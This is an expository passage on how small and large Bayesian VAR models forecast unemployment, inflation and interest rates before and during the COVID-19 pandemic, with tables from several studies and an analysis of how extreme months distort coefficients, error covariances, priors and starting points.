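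Measurement error matters far more in an extreme month. If both models had forecast an unemployment rate 10 points below the published figure for April 2020, that month would have lowered the large model's cumulative log score by about 703. Counting the misclassified layoffs correctly would have raised the published rate by roughly 5 points, and the same forecasts would then have lowered the score by about 1,582.

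## Run unmodified small and large models through 2020

A forecaster who ignored the pandemic would have kept forecasting with her 2019 model, adding each new month of data as it came out. Two studies show how this would have worked for models of different sizes. Both use Bayesian VARs with a Minnesota-type prior and normal shocks of constant variance, and both give April 2020 the same weight in estimation as any other month.

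### Three, six and fifteen variables

Huber and Marcellino estimated their standard models as benchmarks for coarsening, a method that gives the data less weight. The 6-variable model adds two measures of bank reserves and the real money stock to the three target variables. The 15-variable model adds nine more series, including industrial production, personal income, working hours, housing starts and share prices. Only this largest model contains direct information on the real economy besides unemployment. Every model has 13 lags, and most series enter in levels instead of growth rates.

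At the first forecast date, each equation of the 15-variable model had 196 coefficients and about 317 usable months of data, so the estimates depended heavily on the prior. Huber and Marcellino chose the prior's tightness, $\lambda$, by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the whole estimation sample under the model and prior.

Huber and Marcellino's forecasts cover the 241 months from July 2001 to July 2021 (they write 288, which doesn't match these dates). They report results with and without the 19 months after December 2019, which are only 8 percent of the total. In the table, the error ratio is the 3-variable model's mean absolute error divided by the 15-variable model's, so a ratio below 1 favours the small model. The score gap is the small model's average log score minus the large model's, so a positive gap also favours the small model. The cumulative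 difference $D_T$ uses the opposite sign convention.

| Target and horizon | Error ratio, to Dec 2019 | Error ratio, to July 2021 | Score gap, to Dec 2019 | Score gap, to July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 month | 1.01 | 0.86 | −0.04 | +2.41 |
| Unemployment, 3 months | 1.06 | 0.87 | −0.20 | +3.71 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | 1.12 | 0.24 | +0.45 | +0.56 |
| Inflation, 1 month | 0.89 | 0.90 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
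| Inflation, 3 months | 0.91 | 0.91 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Inflation, 12 months | 0.84 | 0.44 | +0.35 | +0.36 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Federal funds rate, 3 months | 0.52 | 0.57 | +0.27 | +0.26 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 0.63 | 0.48 | +0.31 | +0.31 |

The ranking clearly reversed for point forecasts of unemployment. Up to 2019, the small model's errors were larger than the large model's at every horizon, by 1 percent at one month and 12 percent at one year. Over the full period, which adds 19 months, they were 14 percent smaller at one month and 76 percent smaller at one year. Huber and Marcellino call the full-period result surprising because Bańbura and colleagues had found that larger models forecast employment better. Huber and Marcellino attribute the result to the pandemic, when outliers in the unemployment rate probably made the large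 model's coefficients unstable.

The small model moved ahead because the large one became much less accurate, which the ratios alone don't show. At one year, the large model's mean absolute error was 0.49 up to 2019 and 2.61 over the whole period. Multiplying by the ratios gives the small model's errors, about 0.55 and 0.63. For 19 months to raise a 20-year average that much, the large model's one-year errors in those months must have been roughly fifty times their earlier size. The small model's errors also grew, to about three times their earlier size.

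The large model's average log score at one year fell only from −2.40 to −2.58. Narrow densities would have scored far worse with errors of that size, so the model's one-year densities must have become extremely wide. This is why the score gap for one-year unemployment rose only from 0.45 to 0.56 while the error ratio fell sharply.

At the one-month horizon, the log score changed much more than the errors. Both models failed badly because neither could have predicted April 2020 from data up to March. The large model's average score fell from 0.94 to −6.32 and the small model's from 0.90 to −3.91. The small model's lead of 2.41 comes almost entirely from the 19 pandemic months, when it gave the extreme outcomes slightly higher, though still very low, probabilities.

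Whether the models' ranking for one-year unemployment forecasts reversed depends on the measure. By absolute error, the large model led before 2020 and the small one afterwards. By log score, the small model already led before 2020, by 0.45 a month, even though its errors were 12 percent larger. Its lead must come from the shape or width of the densities. If the one-year errors had been normal with constant variance, a density of the right width would have scored about −0.9 for the large model and −1.0 for the small one. The actual scores were −2.40 and −1.95, so both models' densities misrepresented the uncertainty a year ahead, the large model's more severely. At one month, the large model's score of 0.94 was about what its errors would imply.

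The 6-variable model's results do not fit a simple rule about size. Before 2020 its unemployment forecasts were the worst of the three, with errors 5 percent above the large model's at one month and 23 percent above at one year. Over the whole period its errors were 5 percent below the large model's at one month and 73 percent below at one year, though still above the 3-variable model's. The one-year ranking, from best to worst, went from 15, 3, 6 variables to 3, 6, 15. Adding money and reserves to the small model made its unemployment forecasts worse in both samples. Adding the real-economy series as well improved them until the pandemic.

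### Inflation and interest rates did not reverse

The 3-variable model forecast inflation and the federal funds rate better than the 15-variable model before and after the pandemic, at every horizon, by both error and log score. Up to 2019, it had the smaller error in six of the table's nine comparisons and the higher log score in seven. Over the full period, it did better on both measures in all nine.

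The large model's error for inflation a year ahead, however, nearly doubled from 0.76 to 1.49, while the small model's stayed at about 0.65. Consumer prices moved little in the spring of 2020, and the rapid inflation of 2021 had only begun when the sample ended, so the larger error probably came from the large model's other variables. Over 12 months, extreme forecasts for output or income also distort its forecasts for prices.

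The large model forecast the federal funds rate poorly before 2020, which conflicts with the belief that models with 15 to 20 variables forecast at least as well as models with three. It did poorly partly because the rate stayed close to zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, more than a third of the months up to 2019. The best forecast in those years was no change, but a linear model with many predictors keeps forecasting small movements.

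Another possible reason is that Huber and Marcellino set the prior using the marginal likelihood of all the series in the model. The value of $\lambda$ that suits 15 series jointly may not suit the three that the economist scores.

### Three against twenty variables

Sznajderska and Haug asked whether a BVAR that had forecast well before the pandemic would still do so with no observations dropped, no adjustment for outliers and normally distributed errors. The interest rate in their 3-variable model is the Wu-Xia shadow rate, an estimate of where the short-term rate would be if it could fall below zero. The 20-variable model adds employment, unemployment, housing starts, consumer sentiment, wages, the oil price, further price indices, share prices, an exchange rate and five market interest rates. The data run from January 1990 to November 2021.

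They made 25 sets of pre-pandemic forecasts, from origins between January 2017 and January 2019, and 13 sets of pandemic forecasts, from origins between May 2020 and May 2021. The pandemic forecasts looked no more than six months ahead. The estimation windows they list are rolling, with start and end dates that both move later each time, but elsewhere they describe the windows as expanding. The difference hardly matters for the pandemic results, because the windows are 30 years long and all include April 2020.

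The choice of May 2020 as the first origin matters more. Neither model had to forecast the collapse, which was already in their estimation samples and their forecasts' starting values when they forecast the recovery. Huber and Marcellino's results include both the failure to forecast April 2020 and the collapse's effects on later forecasts, while Sznajderska and Haug's include only the later effects. The table gives the 20-variable model's root mean squared error divided by the 3-variable model's, so here a ratio above 1 favours the small model.

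| Target | Period | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | Before | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Industrial production | During | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| Consumer prices | Before | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Consumer prices | During | 2.11 | 1.98 | 1.79 | 1.38 |
| Shadow interest rate | Before | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Shadow interest rate | During | 4.02 | 4.16 | 3.92 | 2.92 |

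The ranking reversed at every horizon for industrial production and the interest rate. The small model's forecasts also got worse. Its one-month-ahead error rose from about 0.4 to 1.8 percent for industrial production, and from 0.11 to 0.20 percentage points for the interest rate. The large model's one-month-ahead error for the interest rate was 4.02 times the small model's, or about 0.79 points. Central banks usually move their rates by 0.25 points at a time, so such a forecast would have been too inaccurate to be useful.

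The large model's lead before the pandemic looks smaller when measured with absolute instead of squared errors. The one-month ratios are then 0.92 for industrial production and 0.87 for the interest rate. The pandemic ratios stay at 1.30 and 4.02.

Sznajderska and Haug's results for consumer prices are doubtful. The small model's errors before and during the pandemic are identical to the last printed digit at all four horizons and on all three error measures. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, and one set of figures was probably copied into the wrong table. The ratios for prices are reported separately and may still be correct, but they are weak evidence.

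Sznajderska and Haug's log scores are hard to interpret because the note to their table conflicts with their text. The table gives the difference between the two models' scores, which the note defines as the small model's score minus the large model's. By that definition, the small model had the better log score during the pandemic for industrial production and prices, and the large one for the interest rate. But in the text they write that all the measures favour the small model for the interest rate, and that only the log scores favour the large model in a few cases for the other two variables. The note's definition is hard to believe for the interest rate, where the large model's errors were four times those of the small one. The CRPS, for which a higher value is worse, is reported as a ratio and so avoids this ambiguity. The large model's CRPS was 3.3 times the small model's for industrial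 production one month ahead, and 4.6 times for the interest rate. Before the pandemic, the same ratios were 1.00 and 1.11.

The CRPS and the point errors therefore rank the models the same way during the pandemic but differently before it. For the interest rate, the large model had smaller point errors before 2020 but slightly worse densities. As with Huber and Marcellino's one-year unemployment forecasts, the ranking reverses in the point errors, while in the density scores an existing lead only widens.

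Sznajderska and Haug find the two models similar overall and prefer the small one, mainly because it is easier and faster to estimate. They call the large model slightly preferable before the pandemic and the small one better during it, but they found a statistically significant difference in only one of the pandemic comparisons. With only 13 overlapping sets of forecasts, even a fourfold difference in error could fail to reach significance.

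### Why the two studies rank the models differently before 2020

In both studies, the larger model forecast real activity better before the pandemic and worse once the pandemic months were included. The results differ for the interest rate. Huber and Marcellino's small model had half the large model's error even before 2020, while Sznajderska and Haug's large model was 18 percent more accurate than the small one.

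The evaluation periods could account for much of this. Huber and Marcellino's evaluation period includes the seven years in which the federal funds rate stayed near zero. Sznajderska and Haug's forecasts begin in January 2017, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates in regular steps that financial markets largely expected. Their large model can exploit this because it includes the yields on 2-, 5- and 10-year government bonds, which rise when investors expect higher policy rates. Huber and Marcellino's 15 variables include only one comparable series, the gap between the 10-year yield and the federal funds rate, which is less informative about the next few months than a 2-year yield.

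The specification of the models also matters, as Huber and Marcellino's later work shows. In a 2025 revision with Tobias Scheckel, they compared standard models of 3, 9 and 27 variables on forecasts from January 2000 to December 2023. These models have 2 lags instead of 13 and a different form of prior, and more than half of the series in the largest model enter as growth rates. The table gives the results for unemployment over the whole period.

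| Horizon | Squared error, 3 variables | 9 variables | 27 variables | Log score, 3 variables | 9 variables | 27 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 months | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 | −3.32 | −3.42 | −4.11 |
| 12 months | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.06 | −23.32 | −25.66 | −24.96 |

With the pandemic included, the 27-variable model has the smallest unemployment errors one month and three months ahead, and it matches the 3-variable model one year ahead. If the 27-variable model had broken down in 2020 as the 15-variable model did, its average squared error one year ahead would have been many times that of the 3-variable model.

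Huber, Marcellino and Scheckel do not report the standard models' results up to 2019 separately, so the ranking may still have changed in 2020. But the revision shows that a model of 27 variables need not collapse on the pandemic data.

The lags, the transformations, the prior and the sample all changed at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. The number of lags is a plausible cause. With 13 lags, April 2020 remains a predictor in every forecast through May 2021, but with 2 lags it drops out after the forecast for June 2020. Using growth rates could also have helped, since a series that collapses and then recovers has two extreme growth rates before they return to normal, whereas its level stays unusual until the recovery is complete.

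The large model does less well on log scores for unemployment. It scores marginally better than the small model at one month and clearly worse at three months and one year. The gap is far larger for the federal funds rate. One month ahead, both models have a squared error that rounds to 0.01, but the average log score is −16.03 for the 27-variable model and −1.77 for the 3-variable model. An average that low must reflect months in which the outcome fell far out in the tail of a very narrow density, and such scores are sensitive to the method used to compute them.

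### A thousand series and a recession in real time

In contrast, *Testing big data in a big crisis* (Barbaglia, Frattarolo and colleagues, 2023), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the advantage of using many series grew once the pandemic was included. The study nowcasts GDP in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which means estimating the current quarter's figure before the statistical office publishes it. Its 1,134 series include conventional ones, such as industrial production and business surveys, and others from new sources, such as electricity consumption, air pollution, flight numbers, Airbnb reviews, internet searches and the tone of news reports.

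They compared their nowcasts with a random walk over two periods that both start at the end of 2011, one of 33 quarters ending at the end of 2019 and one of 39 quarters ending in mid-2021. The table shows the nowcasts' mean absolute error divided by the random walk's, for nowcasts made in the first and third months of the quarter.

| Nowcast | Period | France | Germany | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
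| First month | To end of 2019 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| First month | To mid-2021 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Third month | To end of 2019 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Third month | To mid-2021 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

In Italy and Spain, the first-month nowcasts were worse than a random walk before the pandemic. When six quarters of 2020 and 2021 were included, their error fell to about a third of the random walk's. Barbaglia and colleagues write that the gains grew in all countries, though in Germany they grew only in the first month. The ratio of Germany's third-month error to the random walk's rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.18. Density forecasts also improved. In Spain, the first-month score for the whole distribution went from 88 percent worse than the random walk's to 43 percent better.

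This does not contradict the results for VARs, because the comparison differs in several ways, including the timing of the information. When a monthly VAR forecasts April 2020 from data up to March, none of its series contains any information about the April lockdowns, whether it has 3 series or 20. GDP for the second quarter appears only in the summer, and even industrial production for April is published with a delay of weeks. But a nowcaster working in May 2020 can already see that electricity use has fallen and that the news is full of closures.

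The study's variable selection supports this explanation. Barbaglia and colleagues used their models' weights to find the most useful series in each quarter. In the second quarter of 2020, the new sources made up about 80 percent of the best variables in Germany and Italy and about 60 percent in France and Spain. From the third quarter on, their share was between 10 and 15 percent, and most of the best variables were conventional statistics, which by then included the effects of the pandemic. Part of the drop is artificial, because the researchers added about 60 conventional series at the end of the year. The useful new series had no publication delay, though some were only monthly. A series also needed a long history to be selected. Mobility data and official COVID-19 statistics arrived quickly but began only in 2020, and none made the list in any quarter.

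Barbaglia and colleagues also ran their procedure without the new sources and tracked the difference in cumulative absolute error. The new sources brought a steady gain before 2020, and the gain jumped at the start of the pandemic. In France and Spain it kept growing through 2020. In Germany, and to a lesser extent in Italy, the new sources helped in the first two quarters of 2020 and then made the nowcasts worse for the rest of the year. The nowcasts worsened because models that used flights or tourism still signalled a decline in the summer, when travel remained restricted, while models that used industrial data signalled a quick recovery.

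The data set had a thousand series, but most of the models were small. Many were regressions of GDP on its own past and one other series. The factor model used 20 indicators, and the Bayesian VAR only a few variables. Barbaglia and colleagues combined all these nowcasts in a weighted average, giving more weight to models that had predicted well. An extreme reading in one series can then distort only the models that contain it, and those models soon get less weight. In a 20-variable VAR, the same reading enters all 20 equations. Having a thousand series to choose from helped because no single indicator was best in every country and quarter.

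The researchers also changed their procedure during 2020. Early in the year their existing models were mostly missing the downturn, so they added new types of model, including neural networks. In April they asked 40 economists how much activity each sector had lost to the lockdowns. They used the answers and the number of days of closure to calculate a likely fall in GDP, and gave less weight to models whose second-quarter nowcasts were far from it. For the third quarter they assumed that the lockdowns had no effect, which favoured models that predicted a recovery. Some of the improvement therefore came from human judgement about the lockdowns, and the results don't separate this from the contribution of the data.

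The random walk was also easy to beat in 2020 because it could not predict either the collapse or the rebound. A model with any information from within the quarter would have beaten it by a wider margin than in a calm year, even if the model's own forecasts had become less accurate.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) finds a similar pattern with another one-variable benchmark, a forecast from inflation's own past. It compares this benchmark with forecasts that use macroeconomic series, at horizons of 1 to 24 months. The macroeconomic series were of limited value from 2015 to 2019 but helped substantially more from 2020 to 2024. The exception is the 12-month horizon, where the benchmark kept an advantage of 9.9 percent in mean absolute error after 2020 because the forecast with macroeconomic series stayed flat while inflation surged in 2021 and 2022.

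## Find out what the extreme months changed inside each model

A bad score in 2020 doesn't show which part of a model failed. A VAR forecast depends on the estimated coefficients, the covariance matrix of the errors, the prior, and the last few months of data, where the forecast starts. An extreme month can distort all four. Economists can separate the effects by changing one of the four at a time and recomputing the forecast. Adding variables makes some of these problems worse and others milder, which helps explain why large models broke down in some studies and held up in others.

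### Re-estimated coefficients

Least squares weights each observation by the square of the predictor's value, so one extreme month can outweigh decades of ordinary ones. Suppose a model forecasts $y$ from last quarter's value of another series $x$, with a Minnesota prior that centres the coefficient on zero. In the version of the prior that most large models use, the estimate is

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_t x_{t-1}\, y_t}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2 + k}, \qquad k = \frac{\hat\sigma_x^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

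Here $\lambda$ is the overall tightness and $\hat\sigma_x$ is the prior's estimate of the typical size of unpredictable movements in $x$. If $x$ is usually about 1 in size, the prior carries as much weight as $k$ ordinary quarters.

In a hypothetical example, $x$ has a typical size of 1 over 120 calm quarters, $\hat\sigma_x$ is also 1, and the data imply a coefficient of 0.5. Then $x$ jumps to 20 in one quarter, and $y$ is −10 in the next. The jump adds 400 to the sum of squares, while all the calm quarters together contribute 120. The table shows the estimated coefficient without a prior and with the values of $\lambda$ that Bańbura and colleagues used for 7, 20 and 131 variables.

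| Tightness $\lambda$ | Weight of the prior, $k$ | Estimate, calm quarters only | Estimate, extreme quarter included |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0 | 0.50 | −0.27 |
| 0.262 | 15 | 0.45 | −0.26 |
| 0.108 | 86 | 0.29 | −0.23 |
| 0.035 | 816 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

Moderate shrinkage hardly helps. Severe shrinkage limits the damage, but it had already removed most of the true relation before the extreme quarter arrived.

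Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, measured such shifts in quarterly US models with data starting at the end of 1988. The smaller model has 6 variables: employment, unemployment, consumption, GDP and two price indices. With normal errors, the coefficient on employment's previous value was 1.28 when the data ended in 2019 and −0.12 when they ended in early 2022. Employment enters in levels, so if the coefficients on its past values sum to 1, a value of 1.28 means that 28 percent of last quarter's change continues into this quarter. A value of −0.12 means that a fall is followed by a rise 112 percent as large, an exaggerated version of the collapse and rebound of 2020.

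The coefficients on the other activity series changed too, so the employment coefficient alone doesn't determine the forecast. But Hartwig found that employment forecasts from early 2021 oscillated when he used coefficients estimated on data through 2020. The oscillations faded once he added data up to early 2022, though the model still projected that GDP would stagnate in the long run. The pandemic barely affected the prior he used, so these changes came from the estimation data.

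The same problem appears in monthly models. Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), in *Pandemic Priors*, estimated an 8-variable US model on data from 1975 to March 2022, with and without separate intercepts for March to August 2020, about 1 percent of the sample. Omitting the separate intercepts lowered the own-lag coefficients of employment, unemployment and consumption, raised that of industrial production, and barely changed those of share prices, interest rates and consumer prices. In forecasts from March 2022, unemployment started to rise almost at once without the separate intercepts but fell for about eight more months with them.

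Extreme months can change a model's estimated coefficients even when the economy itself has not changed. Cascaldi-Garcia also simulated 600 periods of data for four variables from a model with fixed coefficients and added shocks of 5 to 20 standard deviations. With the usual Minnesota prior, the plausible range for a coefficient sometimes excluded its true value, and larger, more persistent shocks made the estimates less accurate. Lenza and Primiceri (2020) reached a similar conclusion from actual data in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*. They estimated that shocks were about 17 times their usual size in March 2020, 70 times in April and 20 times in May. Treating those months as ordinary data made the estimated responses to an unemployment shock explode. When they gave the three months less weight, the responses were very similar to those from data ending in February.

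A larger model has more coefficients that extreme data can distort, and the clearest test of whether this matters comes from the euro area. Bobeica and Hartwig (2021), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, estimated a 7-variable and a 23-variable model on quarterly data from 1980 and then added the first three quarters of 2020. In the small model, the response of inflation to a GDP shock flattened, even though only GDP and the euro area's share of world output had moved by unprecedented amounts. With the same prior, the 23-variable model did worse, and its responses became explosive once the data included the second quarter of 2020. The responses stabilized after Bobeica and Hartwig divided all the model's prior variances by four, which halves $\lambda$, though those for consumption and foreign GDP still shifted.

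They then forecast from the fourth quarter of 2020 with coefficients estimated on different samples, keeping the starting data the same. The small model's forecasts shifted visibly when the sample included 2020, while those of the 23-variable model with the tighter prior hardly moved. This is evidence that the larger model was more stable, but they had too few outcomes to test whether it was more accurate. In Hartwig's American results, the 20-variable model's forecast errors a year ahead were much smaller than the 6-variable model's when both models assumed normally distributed errors.

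The usual automatic method of choosing $\lambda$ would have led to the explosive model instead of the stable one. Bobeica and Hartwig compared the two priors by the marginal likelihood, the criterion Huber and Marcellino had used to set $\lambda$. It was higher for the looser prior, which gives the explosive model, by 169 log points before the pandemic and by 175 after the third quarter of 2020. Nearly all of the gap comes from the decades before 2020, when the looser prior fit better.

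The economist can estimate each model on data up to February 2020 and again on all the data, then divide the change in each coefficient by its standard deviation in the earlier estimate. Carriero and colleagues applied a similar check to their 16-variable model, with January 2020 as the reference. With constant variance, some coefficients changed considerably, mostly those for economic activity. With stochastic volatility, which gives turbulent months less weight, most of them barely changed. Carriero and colleagues also note that Lenza and Primiceri's smaller model already had problems with the March data, while the 16-variable model had them mainly from April. That would be consistent with larger models being less sensitive to extreme months, but the 16-variable model's data also start in 1959, while the smaller model's start in 1988, and a longer sample also reduces the influence of an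 extreme month.

### The covariance and size of the errors

Extreme months also distort $\Sigma$, which affects the width of the forecast and how strongly errors are correlated across variables. In Hartwig's 6-variable model, the average correlation between the errors for unemployment and those for employment, consumption and GDP went from −0.37 in 2019 to −0.91 in early 2022. Based on the squared correlations, the unemployment error would explain about 14 percent of the variance of another activity error before the pandemic and 83 percent afterwards. Hartwig attributes the change entirely to the simultaneous collapse and rebound of these series. He also found a drastic and lasting change in the 20-variable model.

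The estimated variances rise too. Suppose one quarter in 130 has an error 35 times the usual size, roughly what Hartwig reports for the second quarter of 2020 in one of his models. If the coefficients absorb none of it, the estimated standard deviation rises to about 3.2 times its old value. In later calm quarters, a normal density that is 3.2 times too wide scores on average 0.71 lower per variable than one with the correct width. This loss recurs every quarter and shrinks only slowly as new data accumulate.

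Shrinkage does not solve this problem, because the Minnesota prior restrains the coefficients but has little effect on the correlations. When Bobeica and Hartwig applied the tighter prior to their small model, the coefficients became more stable, but the estimated responses to shocks still changed, which they traced to the error correlations. The economist can check for this by comparing the correlation matrix and standard deviations from the two estimation samples. Comparing only the central forecasts would miss the change.

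Adding variables does reduce the share of $\Sigma$ that the pandemic affects. In Hartwig's data, the volatility of seven activity series more than doubled between the 2019 and 2022 calculations. The 6-variable model includes four of these series, and the correlations among them make up 6 of its 15. The 20-variable model includes all seven, and the correlations among them make up 21 of its 190.

This matters most in models that let the size of shocks vary through one factor common to all variables. Most of the 20 series in the large model returned to normal soon after the spring of 2020, which was early evidence that volatility had fallen. Hartwig applied Lenza and Primiceri's method, which scales up all the shocks together from the start of the pandemic, to a 6-variable and a 20-variable model. Estimated volatility decayed slowly in the small model but returned at once to a moderate level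 in the large one. With either this method or a common form of stochastic volatility, the small model's forecast intervals could become extremely wide, while the large model's did not.

Bobeica and Hartwig found a related benefit from adding just one equation to a single-equation model. They estimated how much euro-area inflation rises with the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. All the estimates used errors with fat tails, which let extreme quarters count for less. When they estimated the inflation equation alone, adding the 2020 data cut the slope from 0.089 to 0.059. When they estimated it jointly with an equation for the output gap, the slope barely moved, from 0.085 to 0.084. Inflation was calm in 2020, so the extreme quarter stood out only in the output gap equation. Joint estimation gave that quarter less weight in both equations.

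### A prior recalculated from extreme data

Forecasters usually set the scale estimates $\hat\sigma$ in the Minnesota prior by regressing each series on its own past values and taking the standard deviation of the errors. If they update these estimates every month, the pandemic data change the prior before they affect the coefficients. The table shows Hartwig's scale estimates at the start of 2022 as multiples of those at the end of 2019. The last column uses his outlier-resistant alternative, which fits each series with a median regression and measures the spread of the errors by their median distance from the median.

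| Series | Standard scale estimate, 2022 relative to 2019 | Prior variance tighter by a factor of | Outlier-resistant estimate, 2022 relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 6.46 | 42 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.79 | 23 | 0.99 |
| Consumption | 3.22 | 10 | 0.97 |
| GDP | 2.31 | 5.3 | 1.00 |
| Consumer prices | 1.13 | 1.3 | 1.01 |
| Core consumer spending prices | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.19 |

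The prior variance of a lagged variable's coefficients is inversely proportional to the square of that variable's scale, so multiplying the scale by 6.46 divides the variance by about 42. In Hartwig's version of the prior, this applies to employment's lags in every equation, including those for prices. In the earlier example, with $\lambda = 0.262$, multiplying $\hat\sigma_x$ by 6.46 raises $k$ from 15 to 608. The estimated link between the two series then falls from 0.45 to 0.08, although the data from the 120 calm quarters have not changed.

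Hartwig isolated this effect by estimating both models on data up to 2019 and changing only the data used to calculate the prior, which ended in 2019, 2020 or early 2022. When the prior included the later data, other variables responded much less to an employment shock in both models, and the historical link between employment and prices broke down. The economist can run the same check on her own model. She should also print the scale estimates at every forecast date, because a jump in one of them is easy to spot.

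The tighter prior can improve some forecasts because it suppresses false relations along with true ones. In the example, it moves the distorted estimate from −0.26 to −0.12. Hartwig found that the recalculated prior reduced overshooting in forecasts of real activity early in the pandemic, but it also kept the 20-variable model from tracking the rise of inflation in 2021. An economist who scored only employment and GDP forecasts could therefore conclude that the recalculated prior was an improvement.

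The recalculation made the standard Minnesota prior fit the data worse relative to a crude prior that treats every lag alike. In the 6-variable model with normal errors, the standard prior beat the crude one by 75 log points before the pandemic and lost to it by 20 after the recalculation. Under Hartwig's most flexible error assumptions, switching from the standard to the outlier-resistant calculation improved the fit by 38 log points in the 6-variable model and by 115 in the 20-variable one. The larger total mostly reflects the larger number of variables, since the gain per variable was about the same (6.3 and 5.8). The average scale estimate rose by a factor of 2.0 in the large model, compared with 3.2 in the small one, because many of the large model's added series are prices and financial variables.

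If the economist also re-estimates the overall tightness $\lambda$, the net effect is harder to predict. Lenza and Primiceri found that treating the pandemic months as ordinary data pushed $\lambda$ up, which means less shrinkage, because the model could fit the extreme readings only if its coefficients moved. Bobeica and Hartwig found no change in the preferred setting for their euro-area models, though their main comparison covered only a few settings. In Sznajderska and Haug's 20-variable model, the chosen $\lambda$ fell to 0.014. Their paper gives the pre-pandemic value as 0.052 in a table note and 0.021 in the text, so the prior's weight rose either about 14-fold or just over twofold. The small model's $\lambda$ stayed at 0.0943, which suggests they may not have re-estimated it.

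More shrinkage did not fix that 20-variable model, whose interest rate forecasts were four times less accurate than the small model's. The stable 23-variable model in the euro area also had a tighter prior, so tightness alone can't explain the difference between the two models. How tight the prior is on any one series' coefficient depends on $k$, which combines $\lambda$ with the scale estimate. The economist should compare $k$ before and after 2020, since $\lambda$ can rise while the prior on employment becomes far tighter.

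### An extreme starting point

Suppose that none of this happens and the economist keeps the coefficients, covariance matrix and prior of 2019. Her forecast still starts from the data of April 2020. Carriero and colleagues make the point with a one-variable model without an intercept, in which the forecast $h$ months ahead is

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \pi^h\, y_T,$$

where $\pi$ is the coefficient and $y_T$ the last observed value. Let $y$ be the gap between unemployment and its normal level, and let $\pi = 0.97$, which is realistic for a persistent series. Starting from a gap of 10 points, the forecast is 9.7 points after one month and 6.9 after a year. The coefficient may describe past recessions perfectly well, but in 2020 most layoffs were temporary and unemployment fell much faster.

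A distorted coefficient also causes much larger forecast errors when the starting point is extreme. If re-estimation raises $\pi$ from 0.97 to 0.99, the one-year forecast rises from 6.9 to 8.9 points. From an ordinary gap of 0.5 points, the same error would change the forecast by only 0.1 points. Some of the large errors of 2020 therefore came from distortions that would have gone unnoticed in a normal year.

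Carriero and colleagues' 16-variable model shows both effects. With data up to April 2020 and constant variance, it forecast that payroll employment would fall in May at an annualised rate of 136 percent, more than three-quarters of April's fall of about 175 percent on the same logarithmic scale. With stochastic volatility, the forecast fall was 17.8 percent. Payrolls actually rose in May. Stochastic volatility limits the distortion of the coefficients by giving April less weight in estimation, but the forecast still starts from April's data. Distorted coefficients therefore explain most of the gap between the two forecasts, and the starting point explains most of the remaining fall.

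*Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2020) reports the same pattern in a model that combines monthly and quarterly US series. Coefficients estimated on data up to the end of 2019 gave more stable and reasonable forecasts than coefficients updated with each new month. The outlook was still quite pessimistic, because the estimated persistence implied that activity would stay low long after the collapse.

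To measure this effect, the economist holds the coefficients fixed and forecasts twice, once from the actual data and once with the extreme readings replaced by values that are plausible under the model, given the rest of the data. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect of the starting point. She can then repeat the exercise one series at a time to see which readings matter.

Adding variables to a model can increase or reduce the effect of an extreme month on its forecast. Suppose a price equation has a coefficient of 0.01 on last month's employment growth. In an ordinary month, employment grows by 0.2 percent and that term adds 0.002 percentage points to the inflation forecast. After a fall of 14.6 percent, it subtracts 0.15 points, about as much as prices typically rise in a month. A model with seven activity series can have seven such terms, and if all seven are this large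 and have the same sign, the forecast moves by about a full point. But April's extreme readings did not all have the same sign. If income, which rose by about 12 percent, also has a coefficient of 0.01, the two terms nearly cancel and the forecast falls by less than 0.03 points.

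## Treat the pandemic months differently and rank the models again

April 2020 distorts a standard VAR because the model treats it as an ordinary month. An economist can drop the month, give it less weight, replace its readings, or use a model in which extreme shocks can occur at any date. These treatments don't help small and large models equally, so the choice of treatment can change whether a small or a large model forecasts better.

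### Dropping the months

Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song took the simplest approach in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*. They left the extreme months out of the estimation but still started each forecast from the latest data. Their model uses eight monthly and three quarterly US series. They published a forecast every month from April 2020 to August 2021, using coefficients estimated on data up to January 2020, and then compared the results with the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs.

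The forecasts made in the second quarter of 2020 were poor. In April the data did not yet show how severe the downturn would be. By June the forecasts were too pessimistic because they started from a collapsed economy. From July 2020 the model was about as accurate as the survey. Schorfheide and Song therefore recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping every later month.

Dropping the pandemic months assumes that the coefficients did not change and that the economist knows which months to remove. It also removes the shocks from those months from the estimate of $\Sigma$, so the model forecasts as if shocks had stayed at their old size.

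### Scaling the shocks

Lenza and Primiceri object to dropping the data for this last reason. They accept it for estimating coefficients but argue that it vastly understates the uncertainty of forecasts. In their alternative, a factor $s_t$ multiplies all the shocks of a month:

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + s_t u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \Sigma).$$

The factor equals 1 until February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own factor, $\bar s_0$, $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$, which the data determine. After May the factor decays toward 1:

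$$s_{t^*+j} = 1 + (\bar s_2 - 1)\,\rho^{\,j-2},$$

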